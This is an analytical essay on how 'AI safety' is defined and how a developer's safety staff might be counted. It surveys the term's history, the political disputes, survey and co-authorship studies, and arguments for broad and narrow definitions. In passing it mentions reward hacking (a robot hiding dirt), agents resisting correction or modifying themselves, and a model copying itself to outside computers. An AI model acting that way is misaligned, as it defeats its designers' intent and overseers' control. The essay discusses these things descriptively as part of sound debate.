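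The panel offers no definition of AI safety that could be used to count safety work. Its subject is the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, and Moon (2026), in *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, quotes its view that AI is "neither inherently good nor bad". Only the domain on culture and individual flourishing has "safety" in its title, and there the word refers to children. A developer could cite the panel as good support for the claim that privacy matters, but would find very little support there for counting its privacy staff as safety staff. If it used the panel's scope to count them anyway, it would also need a rule to exclude beneficial uses, because otherwise a team that builds a crop-planning tool for farmers would count too.

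## The dispute over who may call their work AI safety

People who can call their work AI safety may gain research grants, seats on public bodies, influence over laws and a better reputation. Whether a broad or narrow definition helps them more depends on their work. A developer's count of its own safety work deserves some caution because the developer chose the definition and has an interest in the result.

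### What comes with the label

Research money is the easiest of these to trace. Someone who studies how software decides benefit claims would have fitted the UK institute's "systemic safety" grants much more easily than the security fund it set up after changing its name. Researchers who study weapons or loss of control gain from the narrower use of the term, unless the broader one attracts enough extra money to offset the added competition.

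A broad definition also gives more kinds of experts a claim to a seat on a safety body. In March 2024, the committee of executives, academics and others that advises the White House on AI held a panel on what the term should cover. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reports one attendee's impression that the industry increasingly wanted the term to cover more than physical threats. A few months earlier, the organisers of the Bletchley summit, which was narrower in scope, had left out most civil society groups.

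The definition can determine which companies a law regulates. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a matter of "safe and effective systems", with SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Firms that sell hiring software benefit from the bill's definition, since a law based on it would place no requirements on them, while the Blueprint's definition benefits people whom an algorithm turns down for a job or a loan.

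Either use of the label can help a developer's reputation. A broad definition doubles the safety staff that the hypothetical developer can report, from 30 to 60. Talk of catastrophe also has commercial value, according to Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, because a warning that a product could end humanity advertises how powerful it is. But the label can also harm a developer. In October 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that its public positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

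### From a small circle to an umbrella term

The worry that machines could threaten people is older than the phrase "AI safety". Wang traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that as machines became more efficient, they might come to dominate people. Lin and colleagues recount that from the mid-2000s, researchers who expected a superintelligence to emerge one day began to study how to keep it controllable and beneficial. Axios' 2024 article *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* dates the phrase to about ten years earlier, among people who feared that an advanced AI might destroy civilisation.

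David Krueger, a computer scientist who has long belonged to that circle, argues in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that its members then widened the term, around 2015, to make work on extinction risk look more respectable. The wider term included such things as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. It set out five technical problems, including "reward hacking", where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. A cleaning robot might do this by hiding dirt, and a superintelligence might do it too. Krueger thinks the widening partly worked, but this account is one participant's interpretation of other people's motives.

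Researchers on algorithmic bias and accountability were meanwhile building their own field. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how AI safety and AI ethics both took shape from the mid-2010s, with ethics researchers gathering around principles such as fairness, privacy and accountability and new conferences such as FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). Albergotti writes that until the early 2020s, people who studied bias or surveillance did not think of themselves as working on AI safety. Some people in the extinction-focused circle, however, classified ethics as "short-term safety" and their own work as "long-term safety". Krueger disliked these terms because they implied that extinction was a distant risk.

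After "AI safety" came to include work such as making cars crash-proof, some of the people who had broadened the term wanted a more specific one. They began to use "alignment" for the problem of keeping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals that conflict with its makers' or humanity's. Others chose "existential safety", which appears in the title of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). Krueger says people popularised that term to fight "exactly this dilution" of "AI safety". The distinction still mattered when the UK institute appointed Krueger and Yarin Gal as research directors. Gal called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher.

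The terms "alignment" and "safety" have since partly swapped connotations. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." Krueger remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. A team's name is therefore poor evidence of what it works on, especially if the name is several years old.

### The statements of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Its signatories, who included leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies, said that reducing this risk should be "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

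*Nature* responded with an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". The editors concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. A week later, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research".

Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the White House Blueprint, argued for a broad meaning of AI safety instead of attacking the narrow one. She wrote in *Science* that people use unchecked digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights and democracy. She argued that anyone who wants advanced AI to be safe must also understand and reduce the threats to those values.

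### Guardrails and the charge of "woke" safety

By 2024 companies were using "safety" for nearly everything that restrained a chatbot, including guardrails to reduce lies, hate speech and dangerous instructions. Google moved 90% of its Responsible Innovation Team, an ethics group, into a department called Trust and Safety. A count of safety staff by department would have risen, even if the people who moved kept doing the same work.

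Guardrails against bias soon made the term "AI safety" contentious. When Google's Gemini depicted America's founding fathers as Black, conservatives took this as proof that safety meant political correctness. According to Axios, Elon Musk and allies tried to give the term nearly the opposite meaning, removing limits on what an AI may say. The investor Mike Solana told Albergotti that mixing up extinction with the diversity of generated images "benefits people obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

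An attendee at the White House committee's panel feared that if one label covered both content moderation and bioweapons, conservatives would see all of it as "woke AI" and work on bioweapon risks would suffer.

About half of this proved correct. In 2025 the US government removed "AI safety" from its research agreements and its institute's name, but kept chemical and biological weapons among the institute's priorities. The weapons work seems to have survived under another name, although the label became a liability. Krueger likewise writes that the Trump administration and technology interests used AI safety's association with "wokeness" to dismiss widely held worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction, and that this was easier because racial and gender bias had been major targets of early safety work on language models.

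### Complaints about neglect

Critics of extinction talk say that it draws attention, money and talent away from people whom AI already harms. Lennard (2026) argued this in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, written in September after Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown. Whatever the executives believe, Lennard argues, such talk is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard also found the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing at the time. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says the extinction story was "imposed by the AI industry itself". That is hard to reconcile with the term's history, since small groups of researchers were telling the story well before there was much of an industry to profit from it. Lennard's argument does not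 depend on who started the extinction story.

At least one public body has taken up the complaint. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee did not rule out catastrophe. Its list of immediate issues differed from the bias researchers' list because it included cyberattacks and terrorist content.

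On the other side, some researchers say that a broad label hides how little anyone does to prevent extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known of them, told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone needs a different name from making banks' loan software fair, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Yudkowsky also said that most people who study AI bias have been scornful of extinction risk and stretch every term for work against it "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts", but called this a guess and offered no evidence of such a plan. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which also concentrates on existential risks, made a milder request: "It's better to just be more precise about the concerns that you have."

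Nelson disputes this history, telling Albergotti that academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always used a broad definition and that the British government was trying to change it. Both histories can be true of the people they describe, since trust and safety departments did deal with a wide range of harms and the circle around Yudkowsky did use "AI safety" to refer to catastrophes. Neither group can settle what the term means now by claiming to have used it first.

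The worry about hidden neglect is justified even without a hostile plan. Suppose the hypothetical developer moves all 12 people on its weapons team to privacy. Its harm-inclusive count stays at 60, while its catastrophic-risk count falls from 30 to 18. Critics of extinction talk can raise the same worry about the catastrophic-risk count, since the developer could close its privacy and bias teams without changing it. If a developer publishes both figures, readers can see either kind of neglect.

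### A test of the diversion claim

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

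Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the diversion claim holds for individuals, the extinction headlines should lower ratings of immediate harms. The table gives the change in those ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
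| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them, scale of 1 to 10 | Not reported | Not reported | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, scale of 1 to 10 | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, scale of 1 to 10 | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The drop of 0.42 in perceived impact is the only sign of diversion. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The rise of 0.18 was the only change in the table that clearly remained significant after the correction. The extinction headlines raised concern about extinction by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Even so, participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than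 extinction, and more likely to do so.

This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public forget about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A minister may worry equally about deepfakes and pandemics but have time in parliament for only one bill, and a foundation that cares about both still has a fixed budget. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in the second study whether they supported AI regulation, but survey support does not show what governments do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the result is evidence against a simple version of the claim about individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

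People who worry about extinction have sometimes drawn a stronger conclusion from the experiments. The LessWrong forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites them as evidence that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones.

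Testing the institutional claim would require tracking budgets and staff over several years to see whether work on present harms shrank when work on catastrophes grew. The UK institute's decision to drop bias in 2025 is at best ambiguous evidence for the claim, because ministers justified the change on security grounds and assigned bias to another programme.

### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how far apart the safety and ethics research communities are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety or "algorithmic bias" for ethics. They then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

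A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one that matched both as mixed. The two pure groups made up 45% and 46% of the papers. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by their papers in the same way. They then drew a network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

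They found that 83.1% of links joined authors in the same community. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% were to another safety author, and the corresponding figure for ethics was 68.2%. The overall share is higher than both because a link between the communities counts against each of them but only once in the total. For every 100 links between the communities, the percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of the 591 links, or 83.1%, are within a community.

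The sum matches the headline figure exactly if every link to a mixed author is left out. The figure therefore seems to cover only people who had worked solely in one field, and 51% of authors in the network were mixed. The separation among the rest is real, since only about half of their links would have fallen within a community if they had chosen partners without regard to field. But a single keyword could make an author mixed, and some of the keywords are very similar. For example, "AI transparency" was on the safety list and "transparency" was on the ethics list.

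Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking one community to the other. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%. Most of this dependence would therefore exist without any divide, because a few people in the network as a whole write with a great many others.

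The study covers only conference papers, not journal articles, preprints or companies' technical reports, so it may miss much of what developers do. Co-authorship also doesn't show why people work apart. *Studying People to Study AI* cites Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who describe four ways the communities deal with each other: open confrontation, ignoring one another, coexisting in separate compartments, and critical bridging. Only critical bridging would be likely to produce joint papers, so the other three would look alike in the co-authorship network.

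The mixed authors matter most when counting a developer's safety work, because a count that assigns each researcher to a "safety" or an "ethics" community would misdescribe about half of those who publish repeatedly. Classifying projects instead of researchers avoids the problem.

### "Safe" as a claim about companies

The two communities still publish separately in late 2026. On 10 November, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published Butalid and Wright (2026), *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 8)*, subtitled "Power, Fracture, Resistance". According to AIhub's *State of AI Ethics 2026 report released* (2026), the report's 91 contributors examine who holds power over AI, where governance falls short, and how communities try to influence decisions that affect them. Much of this concerns who makes decisions about AI, which a harm-based definition of safety would not cover. One contributor,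 Vukosi Marivate, also sits on the UN's scientific panel, so a seat on a public body does not always require calling one's work AI safety.

Eight days later, members of both communities signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", though Anthropic is known for its safety work. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, which appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Nate Soares, who heads an institute concerned with extinction, Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the company Humane Intelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a leader of the accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The signatories allied against one company without agreeing on a definition of AI safety. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director,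 said they "disagree on almost everything", *‘Not a safe AI company’* reports (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic uses the word "safety" very differently. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's president, Daniela Amodei, praising its "safety-first" culture at the stock exchange. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants AI companies to compete on safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, replied for some of the critics that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

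The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. None of these accusations concerns bias or privacy, so "safe" here is close to the catastrophic-risk sense, even though ethicists signed. The accusations also concern the company's conduct, not the size of its safety effort. Anthropic could employ more safety researchers than any competitor and still be "not a safe AI company" if what it builds is dangerous enough. The statement is therefore not evidence that Anthropic has few safety staff, and counting them could not refute it.

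## Arguments for a broad and for a narrow definition

People who argue about the definition of AI safety often mix up what the term should cover with which work matters most. Someone can believe that bias testing is safety work and also that a developer should spend nearly all its safety budget on preventing loss of control. An argument about priorities doesn't justify leaving work out of a count, though it may justify reporting some of it separately.

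### The Safety Conception

The Safety Conception defines AI safety by the aim of preventing or reducing harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many safety researchers would agree with this definition if they saw it. But in practice, the same researchers often treat work on bias or misinformation as marginal or as part of another field.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, which means working out what a word would best mean given what people need it for, and not only how people use it now. They say a concept of AI safety should explain why the field's central projects belong together and help to reduce harm.

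Those central projects differ widely, from philosophical work on whether an intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power to technical work on detecting unusual inputs to a model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the aim of preventing harm connects them. The Catastrophic Conception, which centres on catastrophes from future systems, explains the connection less well, because most technical research uses existing models and could apply to harms of any size. For example, a language model writes both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training data contained similar text.

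They also reject what they call the Engineering Conception, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it uses the methods of safety engineering. That conception would exclude the philosophical work on power-seeking, as well as policy proposals such as licences for large models.

Defenders of the catastrophic-risk boundary can answer part of this argument by including any research that would block a path to catastrophe, even if it uses present systems or also prevents smaller harms. A method that stops both hate speech and bomb instructions would then count. The boundary would exclude only work that is useful solely against smaller harms, and the rest of the field would still have a clear common aim.

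For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare two imaginary research communities. One ranks projects by how much harm of any kind they are likely to prevent, while the other considers only catastrophic harm from future systems. They expect the first community to prevent more harm, because the second rejects some useful projects before assessing their merits. In the second community, an experiment on a current model would also count as safety research only if the researchers argued that the results would apply to future systems, so two very similar experiments could be classified differently.

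One objection to a broad definition is that the field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on preventing catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it would not prevent more harm, but they offer little evidence.

The comparison is weak because it favors the broad community almost by definition, since that community ranks projects by the harm they are likely to prevent. Real funders can't measure that harm well, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that technical work is much easier to assess on systems that already exist. A funder who prefers measurable results may therefore choose a project that makes a hiring tool fairer over one that makes a disaster slightly less likely, even if the second is worth more. Reserving some money for rare disasters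 could correct this. But a funder can do that and still count the fairness project as safety work, so the objection is about priorities and doesn't refute the broad definition.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also recommend that AI companies stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. If a company did this, anyone counting its safety staff would have to start from its projects rather than its departments.

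### What published safety research covers

Another argument for a broad definition draws on what safety researchers publish. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research. They searched two databases for papers that contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage of a system's life. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by starting from 11 influential papers and following citations.

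They then read the titles and abstracts, and finally the full texts. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, did not mention a need for safe AI as part of their motivation, or applied only to one very specific use. This left 383 papers, which they sorted by the type of risk addressed.

| Type of risk | What can go wrong | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise and outliers | Mislabelled or corrupted data mislead a model | 110 |
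| Lack of monitoring | People cannot see how a model reaches its decisions | 72 |
| System misspecification | Developers misjudge what a system needs to do | 66 |
| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals do not match what people want | 57 |
| Unsafe exploration | A robot tries dangerous actions while it learns | 54 |
| Adversarial attack | Someone alters inputs or training data to fool a model | 49 |
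| Non-stationary distribution | Conditions change after training | 47 |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent resists correction or modifies itself | 20 |

The numbers add up to 475, more than the 383 papers, because some papers address more than one type of risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh calculate their percentages from the 475 risk labels, so noise and outliers make up 23.2% in their figures but would make up 28.7% as a share of papers. The papers that discuss extinction directly are in the smallest group, undesirable behaviour.

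Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older work of making aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe. They want a definition that includes people with different reasons for doing the work. In their view, presenting the field as mainly about extinction excludes some researchers, misleads the public, and turns people who doubt that risk against safety measures in general. Broad definitions can also create opposition. American conservatives turned against "AI safety" partly because the term had come to include guardrails against bias.

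The review is good evidence that researchers have long used safety terms for work unrelated to extinction. It gives much less support for counting work on bias or misinformation as safety work, because its search had no terms such as "fair" or "bias" and its eight types of risk are mostly technical faults. The search term "robust" probably also brought in many papers on handling messy data, which a frontier developer might regard as ordinary machine learning.

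The review probably understates work on extinction, too. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that it leaves out most preprints and the online forums where some safety researchers have many of their discussions. It also covers nothing after November 2023. Even a perfect review would only show how people have used the word, and a conceptual engineer could still propose a better use.

### Small harms that add up

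A severity threshold assumes that large and small harms are separate problems. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, uses "catastrophe" to mean a single decisive event, and not a combination of events that is bad in sum. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could also cause an existential catastrophe gradually:

1. AI causes many moderate disruptions, such as propaganda, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses.
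2. These disruptions make each other worse and weaken the institutions that help a society recover from shocks.
3. A shock that the society could once have survived then sets off failures that it can't repair.

For example, a trusted government might contain a run on the banks by promising to protect people's savings. After years of convincing fakes, people might not believe the promise, or even that the government had made it.

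If Kasirzadeh is right, even a definition limited to catastrophe should cover some social harms. Including a particular harm would require explaining how it weakens a society's ability to recover, which is easier for mass disinformation than for one employer's biased hiring tool. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to decide when accumulated harms become critical, so the argument does not provide a clear rule for which safety work to count. It also would not change a count under California's SB 53, because the law requires the harm to come from a single incident.

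Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that gradual harm deserves attention even if it never ends in collapse. They imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer may be kind, plausible and within the rules, but over several months the chatbot may learn which explanations the person likes and make other views harder to consider.

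A developer can easily miss this kind of harm because there is no single shocking answer to investigate. If a user becomes isolated, the chatbot may have caused the isolation, or the user may have turned to the chatbot because of it. To tell which, researchers would need to follow users over time and choose a suitable comparison. Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency to underestimate such harms "trajectory neglect".

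They do not claim that these harms outweigh extinction, or that heavy use is always bad, and they cite studies in which people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion. Their comparison with social media only suggests what researchers should look for in chatbots. But it does support the conclusion that a developer who has tested only single answers does not know whether its product is safe to use every day for a year.

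### Scale and irreversibility

The best-known argument for a narrow definition is that the largest harms are far worse than the rest. With about 8 billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, even without counting future generations. Extinction would also leave no one to repair the harm or learn from it, whereas a company can withdraw a biased hiring tool, compensate the people it rejected and build a better one.

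The calculation depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the same project reduced the chance of extinction by only one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average, and a project on dangerous medical advice might easily save more. Kasirzadeh points out that data on unprecedented risks can be scarce or unreliable.

Harms other than the largest sudden disasters can also be hard to undo. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the judgements of more than 270 experts, includes a comment that the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it, which strengthens their position further, and that technical measures alone can't easily reverse this concentration of power. A definition based on irreversibility might therefore have to include market power, which most narrow definitions leave out.

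The scale and irreversibility of catastrophes are good reasons to work on them first, but not to limit the term "AI safety" to them, just as a hospital treats a heart attack before a sprained wrist but counts both people as patients.

### What companies would do anyway

Another argument for concentrating on catastrophes is that companies have weaker incentives to prevent rare disasters than to fix more common problems. A chatbot that invents facts loses customers, and a hiring tool that discriminates may lead to a lawsuit. But most of the damage from a rare disaster would fall on people outside the company.

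Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a model that could cause a disaster costing the world $50 trillion. A $1 billion safeguard would reduce the chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. This would save the world $50 billion on average, far more than the safeguard costs. But the company cannot lose more than the $500 billion it is worth, so the safeguard would save the company at most $500 million on average. A company that considered only its own losses would not buy it.

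*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, quotes a 2007 paper by Matheny that calls extinction risks "market failures" because a person who pays to reduce such a risk gets no noticeable benefit in return. Matheny concludes that human survival may need deliberate policies to protect it.

The argument is much weaker on bias than on reliability. The customer for a hiring tool is the employer, and a rejected applicant may never find out that software made the decision, let alone that it was biased. Some harms to users are profitable. In the draft *Risk of What?*, Fearnley and colleagues describe systems that exploit people's habits and emotions to keep them using a product. Lawsuits can change a company's incentives, but sometimes only after someone has died. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.ai, alleging that its chatbot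 had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company denied the allegations.

Companies now also have reasons to prevent catastrophes that the simple version of the argument leaves out. SB 53 gives large frontier developers legal duties, and some developers promote their products as safe. Their incentive is probably still weaker than the public's, since a company cannot pay for damage far beyond its own value.

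This argument is also about priorities, but it affects how to read a count. An outsider can learn little about how much a developer would give up for safety from work the developer would do anyway to keep its customers. Someone who wants to know that could ask for a separate figure for reliability work and still agree that such work prevents harm.

### Losing precision

The last argument for a narrow definition is that people can learn very little from hearing that a company works on "safety" if the word covers every bad effect of AI. Fearnley and colleagues quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the Bletchley Declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti made the point by comparison with an American agency that protects people from physical harm at work. Few would expect the same agency to prevent discrimination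 and find new jobs for laid-off workers.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, worried that people would misunderstand the related word "alignment". Companies use alignment methods to make chatbots cautious and polite, and people who find these chatbots annoying may conclude that alignment means "making AI systems inoffensive". In a reply to Christiano, Casper shares this worry but denies that work on extinction risk and work on near-term problems are separate.

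A broad definition does not have to be vague, however. "Research that aims to prevent harm from AI" is fairly clear, and people can add narrower terms within it. Critch and Krueger did this with "existential safety", their term for protecting humanity's survival. They wrote in 2020 that AI systems of the time were too limited to threaten that survival. But they also described ways in which problems with those systems could bear on it later:

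- Some safety problems are also relevant to survival. A method that keeps a self-driving car from hitting people might help to control a far more powerful system.
- Some safety methods work only on weak systems. If developers relied on such a method later, it could give them a false sense of security.
- Some ethical problems could become matters of survival. Who answers for an AI system's decisions is a question of ethics when the system ranks job applicants, but it could affect everyone's survival if AI ran much of the world.

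The terms overlap because one project can serve several purposes. Critch and Krueger note that researchers often explain work relevant to extinction in terms of smaller, more concrete problems. Counting only papers that mention extinction will therefore miss some of the relevant research.

Each side thinks the other's definition helps developers look safer than they are. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that a company could talk about future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. Fearnley and Habli describe a risk that companies present ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. A developer could do both. Publishing the breakdown behind a total would make it much harder to present ordinary improvements as safety work, but it would do little about resistance to regulation, which concerns lobbying rather than team size.

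### Safety engineers between the two

Safety engineers have reasons to object to both definitions. Fearnley and Habli use "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 to describe how words about harm widen over time. "Bullying", for instance, meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a child against someone with less power in the 1970s. It has since widened vertically, to include milder acts that may happen only once, and horizontally, to include adults at work and messages online.

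The meaning of "safety" has widened in the same two directions, to include milder harms and new kinds of harm. Engineers traditionally counted death, injury and severe psychological damage as harm to health, whereas AI researchers now also consider milder effects, such as dependence on a chatbot. The new kinds of harm include systemic injustice and extinction.

Fearnley and Habli think a broader view of safety can help developers notice how different risks interact. It could also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If safety can mean many things, the writer of a safety case has to state which harms the case covers. But they warn that if everything becomes a safety issue, the concept may be too broad to use. They do not decide whether the widening is good or bad overall.

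Fearnley and colleagues, including Habli, had taken a firmer position in *Risk of What?* in January 2025. They would add psychological harm to physical harm but leave out systemic harm. Their main reason is practical. Engineers assessing a risk have to identify it, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable. They can hardly do any of this for systemic harms, because these develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy.

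They consider psychological harm more manageable and give the example of a chatbot that produces abusive content. Engineers would put this event in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. They would then add measures to prevent it, such as more testing with hostile prompts, and measures to limit the damage, such as a cap on how much someone can use the chatbot. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 also sets a legal precedent by defining harm as "physical or psychological".

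Their definition of psychological harm is broad enough to include passing frustration. An annoying chatbot could still count as safe, because a safe system may pose an *acceptable* risk of harm.

Psychological harm is hard to separate from systemic harm. Fearnley and colleagues think people probably suffered psychologically when faulty software denied them care or falsely accused them of owing money. Many people rejected by a biased hiring tool must suffer in the same way. A developer could therefore count its bias team's work as preventing psychological harm, even though *Risk of What?* classifies discrimination as a systemic harm. Their practical reason for excluding systemic harms, that these are hard to assess with ordinary engineering methods, would also exclude loss of control. Loss of control is at least as hard to assess this way as discrimination, yet it falls under their definition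 because it could cause enormous physical harm.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects mainly to using the word "safety" for the safeguards inside a model. Like Roel Dobbe, it locates safety in people and institutions, and it calls those safeguards security measures. One reason is that the developer chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and then judges its own work. The paper accepts that the safeguards are necessary and leaves open how well they work. It also argues that incident reports should cover who made the decisions as well as what the model did, and that responsibility should extend back to the people whose judgement is built into the model. Someone who agreed with the paper might count no safety staff at a developer and still want it to keep everyone who works on these safeguards.

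### Matching the definition to the question

None of these arguments shows that one definition suits every count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a fairly strong case for using "AI safety" broadly as the name of the field. Someone who wants to know something more specific about a developer can still use a narrower definition, as long as they name it.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) examines how research addresses anti-Blackness. It uses language models to classify research and gives them a definition of AI safety that covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control, help with weapons and catastrophic risk. It adopts this definition because the definition determines which risks lead companies to act under their own policies. The choice does not imply that race has nothing to do with safety.

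The hypothetical developer with 400 research staff shows how much the answer depends on the question.

| Question | What to count | People | Share of research staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How many people work on the risks that SB 53 covers? | Catastrophic risks as the law defines them | 30 | 7.5% |
| How many people prepare for loss of control? | Human oversight and shutdown | 8 | 2% |
| How many people protect users and the public from harm? | All harms from AI | 60 | 15% |

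For legal compliance, the right definition is the one in the law, even if it seems arbitrary. Staff counts are only background information for this purpose, because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish certain documents and report certain incidents but sets no minimum number of safety researchers. A company with 30 people working on catastrophic risk could still break the law by failing to report a reportable incident.

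Measuring preparation for loss of control requires a definition even narrower than the catastrophic-risk boundary. The 12 people who work on weapons tests and filters may prevent a terrible attack, but they do little to keep a model under its developer's control. The ten people who protect the model from theft are harder to classify. If they also stop the model from copying itself to outside computers, including them brings the count to 18, or 4.5%.

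The harm-inclusive boundary suits readers who want to know how a developer treats its users and the public. A definition limited to users would be too narrow, because a hiring tool can reject people who have never used it. Half of the 60 people work on catastrophic risks, so readers mainly interested in everyday harms should ask for the other 30 to be reported separately.

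## Sorting a developer's work by the Report's categories

Sorting a developer's safety work means deciding which harm each project reduces and putting the people on that project in the matching category. The International AI Safety Report has a useful set of categories because it covers many kinds of harm and has advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. A count still needs some rules of its own, because Bengio and colleagues use the categories to organise evidence about risks, not to count staff, and they warn that a risk can fit more than one.

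### The procedure

1. Fix the edition of the Report and the date of the staff list.
2. List the developer's projects and the number of people on each.
3. Write down the harm that each project reduces.
4. Assign each project to the section of the Report that covers this harm, or to none.
5. Record every doubtful case, with the decision and the reason for it.
6. Have a second person code a sample independently, and report how often the two agree.

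The person counting chooses the edition of the Report first, because someone who has already seen the totals may prefer the edition whose list gives the more convenient one. The count needs a date because people move between projects and fast-growing companies hire every month. Someone who splits the week equally between two projects counts as half a person on each.

The list should contain projects rather than teams, because team descriptions are usually too general to sort. Anthropic's *Research* page, for example, describes seven groups without naming a specific harm. The Frontier Red Team "stress-tests AI systems to understand the full extent of their current capabilities". Its projects could deal with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or none of these. An outsider would have to read the team's publications or ask the company to find out.

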